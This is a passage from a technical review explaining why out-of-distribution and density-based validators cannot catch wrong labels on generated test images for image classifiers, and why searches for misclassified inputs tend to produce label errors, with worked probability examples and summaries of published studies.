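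A good CAS isn't proof of a good generator either. Ravuri and Vinyals note that a model that had memorised the training set would score as well as real data. Classifiers can also tolerate a fair number of wrong labels. In Peng and Jin's experiments, adding one wrongly labelled example for every ten correct ones lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy only from 95.30% to 95.11%. On the full ImageNet collection, accuracy rose slightly even with half the labels wrong, a rise they attribute to the extra training in their design. These errors were random, whereas a test generator that keeps turning fives into sixes repeats the same error, which probably affects a classifier more.

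### Results for current generators

Generators newer than those in the 2019 study have not closed the gap. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on thirteen openly available text-to-image models released between 2022 and 2025. With each model, they generated 500 images for each of 200 ImageNet classes, using only the class name as the prompt, and trained a ResNet-50 on those images. Training on real photographs gave 73.0% accuracy, compared with 45.5% for Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022), 19.3% for Flux-dev (2024) and 9.9% for Qwen-Image (August 2025). The decline wasn't entirely steady, since Lumina 2.0, also from 2025, reached 24.7%. Newer models nevertheless scored better on benchmarks of how closely an image follows its prompt.

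Wrong labels don't seem to be the main cause. Classifiers trained on real photographs recognised the generated images comparatively well, which they could hardly have done if most of the images showed the wrong class. Adamkiewicz and colleagues blame poor texture and a lack of variety. They measured density, which is how often generated images fall close to real ones, and coverage, which is the share of real images with a generated image nearby. Many of the models that did badly had high density and low coverage, so their images clustered in a small part of the real range. Detailed captions written from real photographs improved coverage and accuracy but did little for texture. The study covers only open models, so proprietary ones may behave differently.

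Accuracy is very different when the test images are also generated. On held-out images from their own generators, the Qwen-Image classifier scored 97.9% and the Stable Diffusion 1.5 classifier 79.6%, but the Stable Diffusion 1.5 classifier scored higher on real photographs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using synthetic copies of 10,400 photographs of big cats and bears. A developer who selects models using only synthetic data would not notice that they perform poorly on real images.

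Precision and recall remain in use. *GenSyn10* (2026), a dataset made with three open generators released in late 2025, reports a precision of 0.244 and a recall of 0.263 against real CIFAR-10 photographs. The precision means that about three quarters of the generated images lie outside the region that the real ones occupy. This fraction is not an estimate of label errors, because images outside that region can still be recognisable.

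### Twenty wrong labels in a thousand

Even a class-by-class score can miss a small number of label errors. Suppose a tester has 1,000 generated images filed as "5", of which 980 are faultless fives and 20 are clean sixes. Take one feature that averages 10 for fives and 14 for sixes, with a standard deviation of 2 in both cases. By the mixture formula above, the folder as a whole has an average of 10.08 and a standard deviation of about 2.08. Its distance from real fives is

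0.08² + 0.077² ≈ 0.012

whereas a folder that contained only sixes would score 16. Chance alone produces differences of this size. Two random batches of 1,000 correctly labelled fives would also be about 0.012 apart on average, so the tester couldn't tell whether the score reflected the sixes or ordinary sampling.

The effect is so small because the formula squares the differences. If the share of wrong images falls to a tenth, their contribution to the distance falls to about a hundredth. In Chen and colleagues' results, which roughly follow this pattern, the class-by-class FID rose by about 6 points with 20% wrong labels and by about 20 points with 40%. If the pattern held at lower rates, 2% wrong labels would add only about 0.06 to a score of 10.23, but this is a rough extrapolation because they didn't test rates below 20%.

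The distance also doesn't show which 20 images are wrong, because it depends on the images only through the folder's averages and covariances. Precision computed against real fives does classify each image as inside or outside the spheres, and it would fall by at most two percentage points if all the sixes lay outside. But some correct fives would lie outside too. If one in ten did, the tester would have a list of 98 good images and up to 20 mislabelled ones, and would still have to check each image against its label.

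## Why can an image fit the distribution and still have the wrong label?

An image can be typical of the training data and still show a different class from its label, because how common an image is and which class it shows are separate quantities. Probability theory has a symbol for each, so we can work out what a validator misses.

### Three probabilities

Let x be an image and y a class. The density p(x) measures how common images like x are across all classes in the task. The density p(x|y) measures how common they are among images of class y, so p(x|5) covers only the fives. The probability p(y|x) is the chance that an image like x belongs to class y.

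If p(y) is the share of class y in the data, then

p(x) = Σ p(y) p(x|y)

where the sum runs over all classes. Bayes' rule gives the probability of one class as its share of that sum:

p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x)

Validators that learn from images alone estimate p(x) or a stand-in for it, such as reconstruction error. p(x) is a sum with one term per label, so it can be high when only one term is large. For a clean 6, nearly all of the total comes from the term for sixes, while the term for fives is close to zero. The total alone doesn't show which term was large.

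A label is right if p(y|x) is high for the assumed label, and a tester needs p(x|y)p(y) for each label to work that out. Knowing p(x|y) for the assumed label alone isn't enough. For example, a 5 with grey noise in the background has a low p(x|5), because few fives in the training data have noise. But p(5|x) is close to 1, because the image would be even less likely as any other digit.

### Exchanging the labels

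Suppose a generator has produced 1,000 images of digits and all the labels are right. Someone moves each image into the folder for the next digit, so the zeros get the label "1", the ones get the label "2", and the nines get the label "0". The share of correct labels falls from 100% to 0%, but no pixel has changed. Every score that depends only on the images therefore keeps its value, including each image's reconstruction error, the number of images the validator accepts and the FID of the whole collection. A better detector or a different threshold wouldn't help, because even a perfect estimate of p(x) would be the same before and after the relabeling.

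Relabelling a single image doesn't change its score either. A validator that accepts a clean image of a 6 will therefore accept it even when it is labelled "5". Rejecting the image would catch that error, but would also discard a good test when the label is "6".

Scores and label errors may still be related in practice. If the images that have changed class also tend to be the blurriest, a validator that rejects blurry images will happen to remove some label errors. How often this happens depends on the generator, and someone has to look at the images to find out.

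Theorists deliberately leave the class out of the problem. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) describe a learner that is first given samples from one distribution, then inputs from a mixture of that distribution and an unknown one. Its task is to identify which of the two each input came from. They mention that an input may also have a category, as in ordinary classification, and add that "for our purposes, however, we ignore this label."

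Garov and Chaudhuri note that detection without error is impossible in general if the familiar and unknown distributions can produce the same inputs. This limit applies if a tester treats mislabelled images as the unknown distribution. A 6 labelled "5" can be pixel for pixel the same as a 6 labelled "6", so more training data wouldn't separate them. Some of their positive results require a minimum distance between the familiar and the foreign inputs, and no such distance exists between two identical sixes.

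### Two classes on a line

A toy example in which each "image" is a single number shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there are two equally common classes, A and B, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, with A centred at −2 and B at +2. A generator starts from a typical A at x = −2 and increases x while keeping the label A.

At x = 2 the density p(x) is about 0.20, which is close to its peak and exactly the same as at the start. The ratio of the two class probabilities, p(B|x) / p(A|x), is exp(4x), or about 2,981 at x = 2, so the probability that the label A is right is about 0.03%.

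A validator that computes p(x) exactly and has a false-alarm rate of 5% rejects the 5% of real data with the lowest density. Between the two centres, the density is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.054. About 5.3% of the data has a lower density than this, all of it in the outer tails, beyond −3.6 and +3.6. All the real data that the validator rejects is therefore in those tails, and it accepts every point on the path from A to B.

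| x, with the label A | Density p(x) | Probability that A is right | Validator with a 5% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.027 | over 99.9999% | Rejects |
| −2 | 0.200 | 99.97% | Accepts |
| −1 | 0.123 | 98.2% | Accepts |
| 0 | 0.054 | 50% | Accepts |
| 1 | 0.123 | 1.8% | Accepts |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.03% | Accepts |

The validator rejects the point at −4, which is unusual but almost certainly an A, and accepts the point at 2, which is almost certainly a B. It also accepts the point at 0, which is equally likely to be an A or a B. An image like that would be invalid by Riccio and Tonella's definition, since nobody could confidently give it a class.

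The density also rises between 0 and 2. If the generator continues past the boundary, the value looks more familiar while the label becomes less likely to be right. A tester who kept the results with the highest density would prefer the point at 2 to the point at −1.

A stricter threshold helps only with borderline cases. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the validator would also reject values between about −0.3 and 0.3, but it would still accept the point at 2. It would also reject twice as much real data as before.

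Real classes may be further apart than this, but a gap between them protects the label only if the generator can't jump over it. If the centres were at −3 and +3, a validator with a 5% false-alarm rate would reject everything between about −1 and 1. A generator that moved in small steps and had to pass the validator at each step would get stuck before reaching B. But validators usually check only the finished image, and a finished image at +3 would pass.

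### Label blindness

So far we have assumed that the validator uses the exact p(x). Real validators have to estimate it, often from a network's features, and a network trained without labels may discard the details that distinguish the classes. Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, call this label blindness and prove that it must occur under certain conditions.

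A network without labels still needs something to practise on, which Yang and colleagues call a surrogate task. A VAE practises rebuilding its input. SimCLR, a popular self-supervised method, practises recognising that two altered copies come from the same picture. The theorem concerns how much the resulting features retain about the labels, and it measures this by mutual information:

I(a; b) = H(a) − H(a|b)

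H(a) is the entropy of a, meaning the uncertainty about it, and H(a|b) is the uncertainty that remains once you know b. If a and b are independent, knowing b doesn't reduce the uncertainty about a, so their mutual information is zero.

The theorem assumes that an image x consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂. For photographs of faces, these might be the person's identity and their expression. The surrogate task y₁ depends only on x₁, and the labels y₂ depend only on x₂. The features z have to contain everything in the image that is useful for the surrogate task. Among all the features that meet this condition, training is supposed to find those that minimise

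I(x; z) − β I(z; y₁)

The first term is the cost of the information that the features keep, and the second is the reward for information about the task, with β as the weight. Under these assumptions,

I(x₂; z) = 0 and I(y₂; z) = 0

The features contain no information about the labels, so no score computed from them can separate one class from another.

For example, let x₁ and x₂ be independent tosses of a fair coin, and let the task be to report x₁. Training minimizes the number of bits the features keep, minus a reward for doing the task. Features that record only x₁ keep one bit and get a reward of β, so their total is 1 − β. Features that record both tosses keep two bits for the same reward, so their total is 2 − β. This is higher whatever the value of β, so training drops x₂. In the general proof, all features that are good enough for the task get the same reward, so the total is lowest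 for those that keep the least information. Keeping anything about x₂ would raise the total without raising the reward.

Yang and colleagues show that choosing the training images carefully, say by including only happy and sad faces, doesn't avoid the problem. Because x₁ and x₂ are independent, selecting images by expression leaves the mix of identities unchanged, and learning about expressions still doesn't help the network with the surrogate task.

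Exact independence is probably rare, so Yang and colleagues use Fano's inequality for cases where the features contain a little information about the labels. If P(e) is the chance of guessing the class wrongly from the features and there are K classes, then

H_b(e) + P(e) log(K − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y)

where H_b(e) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is wrong. For ten equally common classes, the error rate has to be at least 90% if the features contain no information about the class, which is the same as picking a class at random. With half a bit of information, the minimum is still about 58%.

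The theorem's assumptions are hard to accept for handwritten digits. A VAE has to rebuild the strokes that make a figure a 5 or a 6, so its latent code can hardly be independent of the class. Training also only approximates the minimum in the theorem. The theorem therefore doesn't show that DAIV or SelfOracle lack information about the digit. The label-exchange argument still applies to them, because it holds however much information the features contain.

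### Testing with classes from the same collection

Tests of OOD detectors usually take their out-of-distribution images from another collection, so a detector can succeed by picking up differences in style or background. Yang and colleagues designed a harder test, which they call adjacent OOD detection. They randomly removed 25% of the classes from a collection, trained on the rest, and checked whether the detector could tell images of the missing classes from new images of the known ones. They did this three times, removing different classes each time.

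The study used three collections of photographs in which the classes look alike. The first has about 36,000 photographs of faces, each showing one of seven expressions. The second has 16,185 photographs of 196 car models, and the third has 101,000 photographs of 101 kinds of food.

The results are AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) values. The AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random foreign image as less familiar than a random known one. Suppose three known images have familiarity scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two foreign ones have 0.6 and 0.2. The known image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one known and one foreign image, so the AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%, and the calculation needs no threshold.

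The baseline used an ordinary classifier's maximum softmax probability as its score. Two self-supervised networks, SimCLR and one trained to predict how far an image had been rotated, each had two distance-based scores. Diffusion inpainting covers part of an image in a checkerboard pattern, fills the gaps with a diffusion model, and measures how much the result differs from the original. CLIPN adapts CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures, to recognise when none of the given class names fits an image.

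| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels | 70.8% | 69.2% | 78.8% |
| SimCLR | 52.0–55.0% | 52.5–52.7% | 61.1–64.4% |
| Rotation prediction | 46.1–46.6% | 50.7–51.1% | 49.7–50.7% |
| Diffusion inpainting | 54.7–55.3% | 51.6–53.8% | 52.5–52.9% |
| CLIPN | 44.2–58.7% | 65.0–81.1% | 70.9–84.9% |

The methods that learned without labels mostly performed close to chance. SimCLR did somewhat better on food, presumably because the dishes differ in colours and textures that it learns even without labels. On the faces collection, SimCLR with a nearest-neighbour score reached only 52.0% on unseen expressions, but 99.7% when the foreign images were CIFAR-10 photographs. Someone who saw only the CIFAR-10 result would have thought the detector nearly perfect.

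CLIPN's results depended on the captions it had learned from. Many of these captions name a dish or the make and model of a car, but pictures with the word "angry" in the caption often don't show a face. One shows a fist, for example.

The classifier trained with labels was better than most of the others but not good. When its threshold was set to accept 95% of the known images, it accepted between 81% and 89% of the images from missing classes, compared with the 95% that would have been accepted if 5% of all images had been rejected at random.

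Labels weren't essential in every collection. In the same kind of test on CIFAR-10, SimCLR reached 77.6%, compared with 85.3% for the labelled baseline. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because CIFAR-10's classes, such as airplanes and dogs, look quite different from each other. This supports a moderate reading of the theorem, that features learned without labels can be informative about the classes but aren't guaranteed to be.

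### From unseen classes to wrong labels

The theorem and the experiments concern classes that were missing from the training data. A generated 6 labeled "5" is a different case, since the training data contains thousands of sixes. But part of the result still applies. If a detector's features don't distinguish happy faces from sad ones, it can't detect that a generator has turned a happy face into a sad one and kept the old label.

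A detector with an AUROC of 100% for unseen digits would still accept a mislabelled 6, because its training data included 6s. Better results on OOD benchmarks are therefore no reason to expect fewer label errors.

A mistake in a benchmark shows what happens when a detector has to reject a familiar class. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Balachandran tested a detector on scanned documents and treated memos as the foreign class. The detector's AUROC was 32.6%, far worse than guessing. The network had been trained on memos, and the detector's sample of familiar documents also included them. The detector correctly rated the memos as familiar, but the benchmark counted this as an error.

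Balachandran then removed the memos from the training data, retrained the network and repeated the test. The AUROC rose to 91.1%, and the score for the Mahalanobis distance rose from 55.5% to 93.7%. Even in the earlier, faulty test, a simple classifier trained on the labels had separated the memos from the other documents perfectly. The information about the class was therefore available in that test, but the detectors measured only how familiar a document was.

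This resembles the case of the mislabelled 6, since in both a person wants the detector to reject an input from a class it has learned to accept. Balachandran worked with documents rather than generated images, but the explanation doesn't depend on the type of data. The paper is a preprint by a single researcher.

### Detectors that learn from labels

One could object that label blindness affects only detectors that learn without labels, because the Mahalanobis distance and the maximum softmax probability both use class information that a VAE might lack.

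Both methods compute a value for each class, but in the last step they return only the best value and discard the class it belongs to.

These detectors use the training labels to group images, but the names of the groups don't affect the score. If someone swapped the labels "5" and "6" throughout the training set, the class averages would stay where they were, and each image's distance to the nearest average would be the same as before.

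The example with two classes on a line shows how a label-trained score differs from a density. A label-trained validator can use a classifier that knows the class probabilities exactly, and reject the 5% of real data with the lowest maximum probability. It then rejects values between about −0.4 and 0.4, where the class is uncertain, whereas the density validator accepted them. This is an improvement because it catches ambiguous results from a generator that stops near the boundary. But at x = 2, the classifier gives B a probability of 99.97%, so the validator accepts the point even though its label is A.

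The validator also accepts x = 10, which is eight standard deviations from the nearest centre, because the validator's confidence in B over A rises as x increases. High confidence in a class therefore doesn't mean that the image looks like a member of it.

### What OOD scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, an extended version of their conference paper *Position* (2025), argue that a detector should estimate whether an image comes from a different distribution, but that the usual scores measure something else. Feature-based scores measure how far the image's features are from those of the training images. Scores based on a classifier's output measure how uncertain the classifier's prediction is among the known classes.

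To show the problem with features, Li and colleagues trained a network to classify three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. They then tested it on pictures of dogs. The network had not been trained to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two had almost the same features, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

A classifier's confidence can mislead about whether an image belongs to a collection. Some ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, which makes a classifier unsure even though they belong to ImageNet. The scores separated these photographs from foreign ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. Conversely, a small network trained on cars and trucks confidently classified dogs as trucks. Li and colleagues also tested 14 larger networks on three foreign collections. When they set the maximum softmax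 probability threshold to accept 95% of the real photographs, it also accepted an average of 66.5% of the foreign ones.

One possible remedy is to train the classifier with an extra class for everything else. In Li and colleagues' experiments, this worked only when the foreign images in the test resembled those in training. It also wouldn't help with label errors, since a clean 6 with the wrong label still belongs in the class for sixes.

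Generative models, including VAEs, estimate p(x) more directly, but Li and colleagues argue that p(x) is also the wrong quantity. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an image is foreign depends on the ratio p(x|foreign) / p(x), and a model of the real data estimates only the denominator.

In one of their examples, the real data follow a normal distribution centred at 0 and the foreign data follow one centred at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best model of the real data is also centred at 0. It scores −2 and +2 as equally strange, although foreign values are far more common at +2, and its AUROC is about 86%. Moving the model's centre far to the left makes it a terrible fit for the real data but raises the AUROC to about 92%, because larger values now score as stranger.

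A density also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the tester. Li and colleagues imagine a collection with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If there are as many dogs as cats, each breed of dog is a hundred times rarer than each breed of cat. A model that learned the frequency of every breed would rate all the dogs as more unusual than the cats, even if the task was to detect anything other than dogs and cats.

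What counts as a typical image is also ambiguous in high dimensions. In a standard normal distribution with 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly all samples lie about 28 units away from it. The centre is therefore the most typical point by density, but extremely unusual by distance, because almost no samples lie that close. Li and colleagues see no obvious reason to prefer one statistic over another, so even whether an image resembles the data has no single answer.

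These criticisms concern how well detectors recognise foreign images, and Li and colleagues don't discuss wrong labels on familiar ones. A method that met all their objections and estimated the probability that an image is foreign would still correctly give a clean 6 a low value.

### Replies to the critique

At least two preprints from 2026 respond to Li and colleagues. Balachandran presents the memo result as complementary to their argument. Li and colleagues say the task is badly posed, whereas the error in the document benchmark disappeared once the memos were removed from the training data. But Balachandran also found a similar weakness in 19 tests without that error. A classifier with access to the labels could pick out the foreign class with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, and no detector without the labels did as well.

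Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, agree with only part of the critique. They used recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) from two hospital collections, each with more than 1,000 patients. They altered the recordings in ways that could happen in practice, such as changing the sampling rate or swapping channels, and compared a classifier's scores with those from a generative model trained without labels.

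The classifier's scores largely failed to detect the altered recordings, as Li and colleagues would have predicted. The generative model did considerably better, and improved as the alterations became more severe. This is evidence against dismissing generative detectors, although brain recordings are very different from photographs. Both scores also helped predict the classifier's mistakes. Bomatter and Gouk therefore recommend using both, the generative score to find unfamiliar data and the classifier's to find uncertain cases.

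The combination makes sense for a system that has to decide when to call in a doctor, but when it is used to screen generated tests, it still doesn't check whether the label is right. In the two-class example, a tester who used both validators would reject points in the outer tails and in the uncertain strip in the middle, but would still accept the point at x = 2 with the label A.

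## Why do searches for misclassified images produce wrong labels?

A test input generator keeps changing an image until the classifier's prediction differs from the assumed label. If the classifier is good, the surest way to get a different prediction is to turn the image into one of a different class, which makes the assumed label wrong. The search therefore favours label errors before any validator checks the images.

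### One search, step by step

The genetic algorithm that Maryam and colleagues wrote for their 2024 benchmark works the same way on a VAE, a GAN and a diffusion model. It keeps a group of candidates, discards the worse ones and makes new ones by recombining and altering the rest. Each candidate is a latent vector, which is a code from the model's latent space.

Suppose the seed is the latent vector of a 5. The program turns it into an image and gives up if the classifier doesn't answer 5. Otherwise it makes 25 altered copies of the vector z:

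z′ = z + δε

Here ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and δ is the step size. The model turns the 25 vectors into images, and the classifier under test returns its softmax confidence in each class. The program then gives each image x a fitness:

fitness(x) = σ₅(x) − max σᵢ(x)

where σ₅(x) is the confidence in "5" and the maximum runs over the other nine digits. Lower values are better. An image with a confidence of 0.90 for "5" and 0.07 for "6" has a fitness of 0.83, and one with 0.50 and 0.45 has a fitness of 0.05. As soon as some image has a negative fitness, the program returns the image with the lowest value and stops.

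If there is no such image, the program keeps the ten best vectors and makes 15 new ones. To make each new vector, it picks two of the ten at random, joins the first part of one to the last part of the other, and adds noise. It repeats this for up to 250 rounds, so the classifier may classify 6,250 images for a single seed.

The step size, δ, doubles after a round without improvement and returns to its starting value after an improvement. Maryam and colleagues tried starting values of a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of the range of latent values. From the smaller one, ten rounds in a row without improvement would raise δ to about a tenth of the range, which is no longer a small change to the seed. But with that starting value, the VAE search on MNIST succeeded for only 4 of 99 seeds, probably because small improvements kept resetting the step. With the larger value it succeeded for all 99,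 so a tester who wants many misclassified images has a reason to take bigger steps.

### What a negative fitness shows

The fitness depends on the image, the classifier and the assumed label, but not on the class that people see, so two different kinds of image can end the search. Suppose the assumed label is "5". One image might be a 5 with an odd hook, to which the classifier gives 0.40 for "5" and 0.55 for "6". Its fitness is −0.15, and the classifier is wrong. Another might be a clean 6, with confidences of 0.01 for "5" and 0.98 for "6". Its fitness is −0.97, but the classifier is right and the label is wrong.

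If both images appeared in the same round, the program would return the clean 6, because its fitness is lower. Good classifiers tend to give higher confidence to correct answers, so choosing the image with the lowest fitness probably favours label errors.

Even a generator that rarely changes the class can fill the test log with label errors. Let c be the share of generated images that have changed class, e the classifier's error rate on the others, and r the share of changed images for which the classifier rejects the old label. The share of reported failures that are label errors is then

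cr / (cr + (1 − c)e)

In a hypothetical search of 10,000 images, 200 (2%) have changed class. The classifier rejects the old label on 99% of these, so the search reports 198 of them as failures. The classifier also gets 1% of the other 9,800 images wrong, which adds 98 failures. Of the 296 reported failures, 198 (about 67%) are label errors.

With a better classifier, a larger share of the images the search finds have wrong labels, because the classifier makes fewer real mistakes to find. In the table, r stays at 99% and the other two numbers vary.

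| Images that changed class | Classifier's error rate on the rest | Label errors among reported failures |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 2% | 1% | 67% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% |

An OOD detector can raise the share of label errors further. Suppose it accepts 95% of the label errors, which are clean images that have changed class, but only 80% of the true failures, which more often look odd. About 188 label errors and 78 true failures would remain from the original 296 images, raising the share of label errors from 67% to 71%.

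The calculation treats the images as a random batch, but a search moves towards images where the classifier's answer changes, so both c and e are likely to be higher than for ordinary images. A classifier with a 1% error rate on its test set may err far more often on strange digits, which would lower the share of label errors. The formula also leaves out unreadable images.

### How far the image can move

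Search methods differ in how they limit the distance from the seed. For Sinvad, Kang and colleagues set the fitness to infinity as long as the classifier's answer stays the same. Once it changes, the fitness becomes

|E(x) − E(x₀)|

which is the distance between the latent codes of the new image x and the seed x₀. The search therefore looks for the closest image that gets a different answer. This keeps the image similar to its seed, but it also leads to the region where one digit turns into another. Kang and colleagues intended this, since they wanted images whose class is unclear even to people.

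To check that their generated images lay near the classifier's boundary, researchers switched off random neurons in the classifier and measured how much its answers varied. The variation was 0.75 for generated MNIST images and 0.14 for ordinary test images. The test measures how close the images are to the classifier's boundary, but a person may draw the line between a 4 and a 9 somewhere else.

Kang and colleagues also ran searches that had to reach a chosen class, and these succeeded more often for pairs of digits that are easily confused. They take a high success rate as a sign of a weak spot in the classifier. As evidence, they mixed up the labels of zeros and ones in the training data and found that the success rate rose faster than the ordinary test error. But a high rate could also mean that the two digits lie close together in latent space, in which case some successes would be real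 changes of class.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Dunn, Pouget and colleagues, 2021) describes Feature Perturbations, a method that changes an image while it is being generated. The method uses a BigGAN trained on ImageNet, which generates images from a class name and a random code. It first generates a seed image, say of a palace, and then adds small numbers to the outputs of the first six of the generator's 18 layers. These early layers mostly control high-level features such as the shape and position of objects, and the later layers fill in the rest to match.

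This method starts with all the additions at zero. Unlike the genetic algorithm, it uses calculus to work out how changing each addition would affect the classifier's answer. It then adjusts them until the classifier's confidence in a target class, such as "castle", exceeds its confidence in every other class by a set margin. A cap on the total size of the additions is supposed to keep the label correct.

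Dunn and colleagues tested the method on classifiers with planted faults. One had learned to label a building a palace if the sky was clear and a castle if it was cloudy. In 67% of the tests that changed the classifier's output from "palace" to "castle", the sky had visibly clouded over. These tests are useful because the weather doesn't affect the right answer. The search could change the sky and leave the building alone, but a classifier without such a shortcut may change its output only when the building changes.

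In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, people judged that about 80% of the generated tests kept their label. Dunn and colleagues consider this high enough for the tests to reveal faults, which is reasonable if an engineer checks each image. The rate is less reassuring if someone counts failures automatically or adds the images to a training set.

Methods that change pixels directly can set a much tighter limit. If dᵢ is the change in the i-th colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1, the two usual measures of size are

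‖d‖₂ = √(Σdᵢ²) and ‖d‖∞ = max |dᵢ|

Dunn and colleagues give 3 and 16/255 as typical upper limits for ImageNet. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so spreading a ‖d‖₂ of 3 evenly changes each value by less than 0.01. A change of the same size could instead turn three black pixels white. Neither change would normally turn a palace into a castle, because that takes coordinated changes over a large area.

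Such limits also rule out many harmless changes. If a dog moves across a lawn, many pixels change, but it is still a dog. Dunn and colleagues measured the images from 1,000 seeds, and every one exceeded both pixel limits. People use generative models because they allow changes this large, but such changes lose the protection that a tight pixel limit gives the label.

### Safeguards in the generator

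A class-conditional generator receives the class as a separate input, which stays fixed while the search changes the latent vector. During training, the generator learns to make images that match their labels, so the input "pizza" should keep the image looking like pizza. But the generator has only learned to do this for the latent vectors and layer outputs that occurred in training. A search can reach combinations where the class input has less effect, so the image may no longer show pizza even though the input is still "pizza".

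Text prompts work similarly in diffusion models. At each step the model makes two estimates of the noise to remove, n₁ with the prompt and n₀ without it, and uses

n₀ + s(n₁ − n₀)

where s is the guidance scale. At s = 1 this is simply the estimate with the prompt, and higher values exaggerate the prompt's effect. More guidance ties the image more closely to the text, but can reduce variety and image quality.

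Maryam and colleagues used a guidance scale of 3.5 to generate the seed images and 1.4 to mutate them. They write that this keeps mutated images closer to their label and makes the seeds more diverse, but by their own description of the scale it should do the opposite. The prompt was weaker while the search was trying to lower the classifier's confidence in the prompted class. Between 7% and 82% of their valid diffusion images no longer matched their label, depending on the dataset and step size.

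Clamping, the simplest safeguard, moves any number in the latent vector that falls outside the range seen in training back to the nearest limit. Maryam and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that this was essential for keeping images valid. But clamping can't keep a 5 from becoming a 6 in a VAE trained on all ten digits, because the codes of the training sixes lie within the same limits.

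Clamping doesn't guarantee a readable image either, because it limits each number in the code separately. The MNIST codes have 400 numbers. If each is roughly standard normal, a typical code is about 20 units from the centre. Limits of −4 and 4 would still allow a code with every number at a limit, which is 80 units from the centre.

### Images with more than one right answer

A search that stops near a boundary can also return an image that has no single right label. Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an image x truly ambiguous if

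P(c|x) > 0 for more than one class c

where P(c|x) is the true probability of class c, whatever any particular classifier says.

A classifier's uncertainty is a poor guide to this kind of ambiguity. Weiss and colleagues selected the 300 MNIST test images about which a classifier was least certain, and considered only 18 of them potentially ambiguous. Some of the others were unreadable, and some were clear digits. A search that ends at the classifier's decision boundary can return all three kinds of image, but only the clear digits can be true failures.

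Weiss and colleagues wrote a generator, AmbiGuess, that deliberately makes ambiguous images. For each pair of classes, it trains autoencoders that place the two classes in separate clusters of the latent space, then generates images from points between the clusters. Another network estimates the probability of each class, and AmbiGuess keeps a test image only if the two probabilities differ by no more than 0.25. This produced 10,000 ambiguous test images of digits and 10,000 of clothing.

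Four classifiers trained on a mixture of ordinary and ambiguous images chose the more probable class for an average of 53% of the ambiguous digits, compared with 97% accuracy on ordinary ones. But for 95% of the ambiguous digits, their top two predictions were the two classes that AmbiGuess had combined. The classifiers had identified both digits but chose between them more or less at random. A tester who gives such an image a single label will record a failure about half the time, and more training can't remove these failures.

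The study also compared 16 methods for flagging difficult inputs. The maximum softmax probability separated ambiguous digits from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 96%, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction error reached 62%. A score based on the Mahalanobis distance reached 31%, which means it tended to rank the ambiguous digits as more familiar than the ordinary ones. Yet the autoencoder's reconstruction error detected pictures of clothing almost perfectly.

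Weiss and colleagues had deliberately put similar ambiguous images in the training data. An OOD detector trained without such images might reject more of them. The study also had no independent judges. Weiss and colleagues inspected 300 random images from each dataset, found a few that showed only one class or none, and left an experiment with other people to future work.

### Small changes that alter the class

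Limiting pixel changes doesn't always preserve the label. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that make people see a different digit but leave the classifier's answer the same. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program found the most similar training image of another class, allowing for small shifts and rotations, then copied some of the differing pixels into the original. A second version changed each pixel by at most 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1.

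Forty people each classified 100 digits, half of them unaltered. Tramèr and colleagues counted a change as successful if at least 70% of the judges agreed on the same new digit. Copying pixels succeeded for 55 of the 100 images, and the successful changes altered 26 of the 784 pixels on average. The other version succeeded for 21% of images at a limit of 0.3 and 37% at 0.4. When one of the researchers edited digits by hand within the 0.4 limit, 88% changed class.

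They tested these images on a classifier with a mathematical guarantee. For at least 87% of the MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can make its answer wrong, provided the original label still applies. On the 100 automatically altered images, its answers matched 96% of the original labels but only 63% of the new human labels. On the hand-edited digits, its answers matched just 12% of the human labels.

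A search for misclassified images would miss these cases. If an image filed as "3" now shows a 5 and the classifier still outputs 3, the fitness stays positive and the log records the mistake as a correct answer. For a classifier that makes such mistakes, r in the formula above would be well below 99%, so the log would contain fewer label errors, but more of the classifier's mistakes would go unreported.

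A smaller limit would prevent many of these changes, but Tramèr and colleagues show why no simple measure of distance can reliably show whether an image's class has changed. If a measure always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any image perfectly by giving it the label of its nearest labelled neighbour. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

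Even a program designed to change an image's class can't be relied on to label the result correctly. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports that the algorithm from earlier work doesn't determine the new labels correctly, and uses human labels instead.

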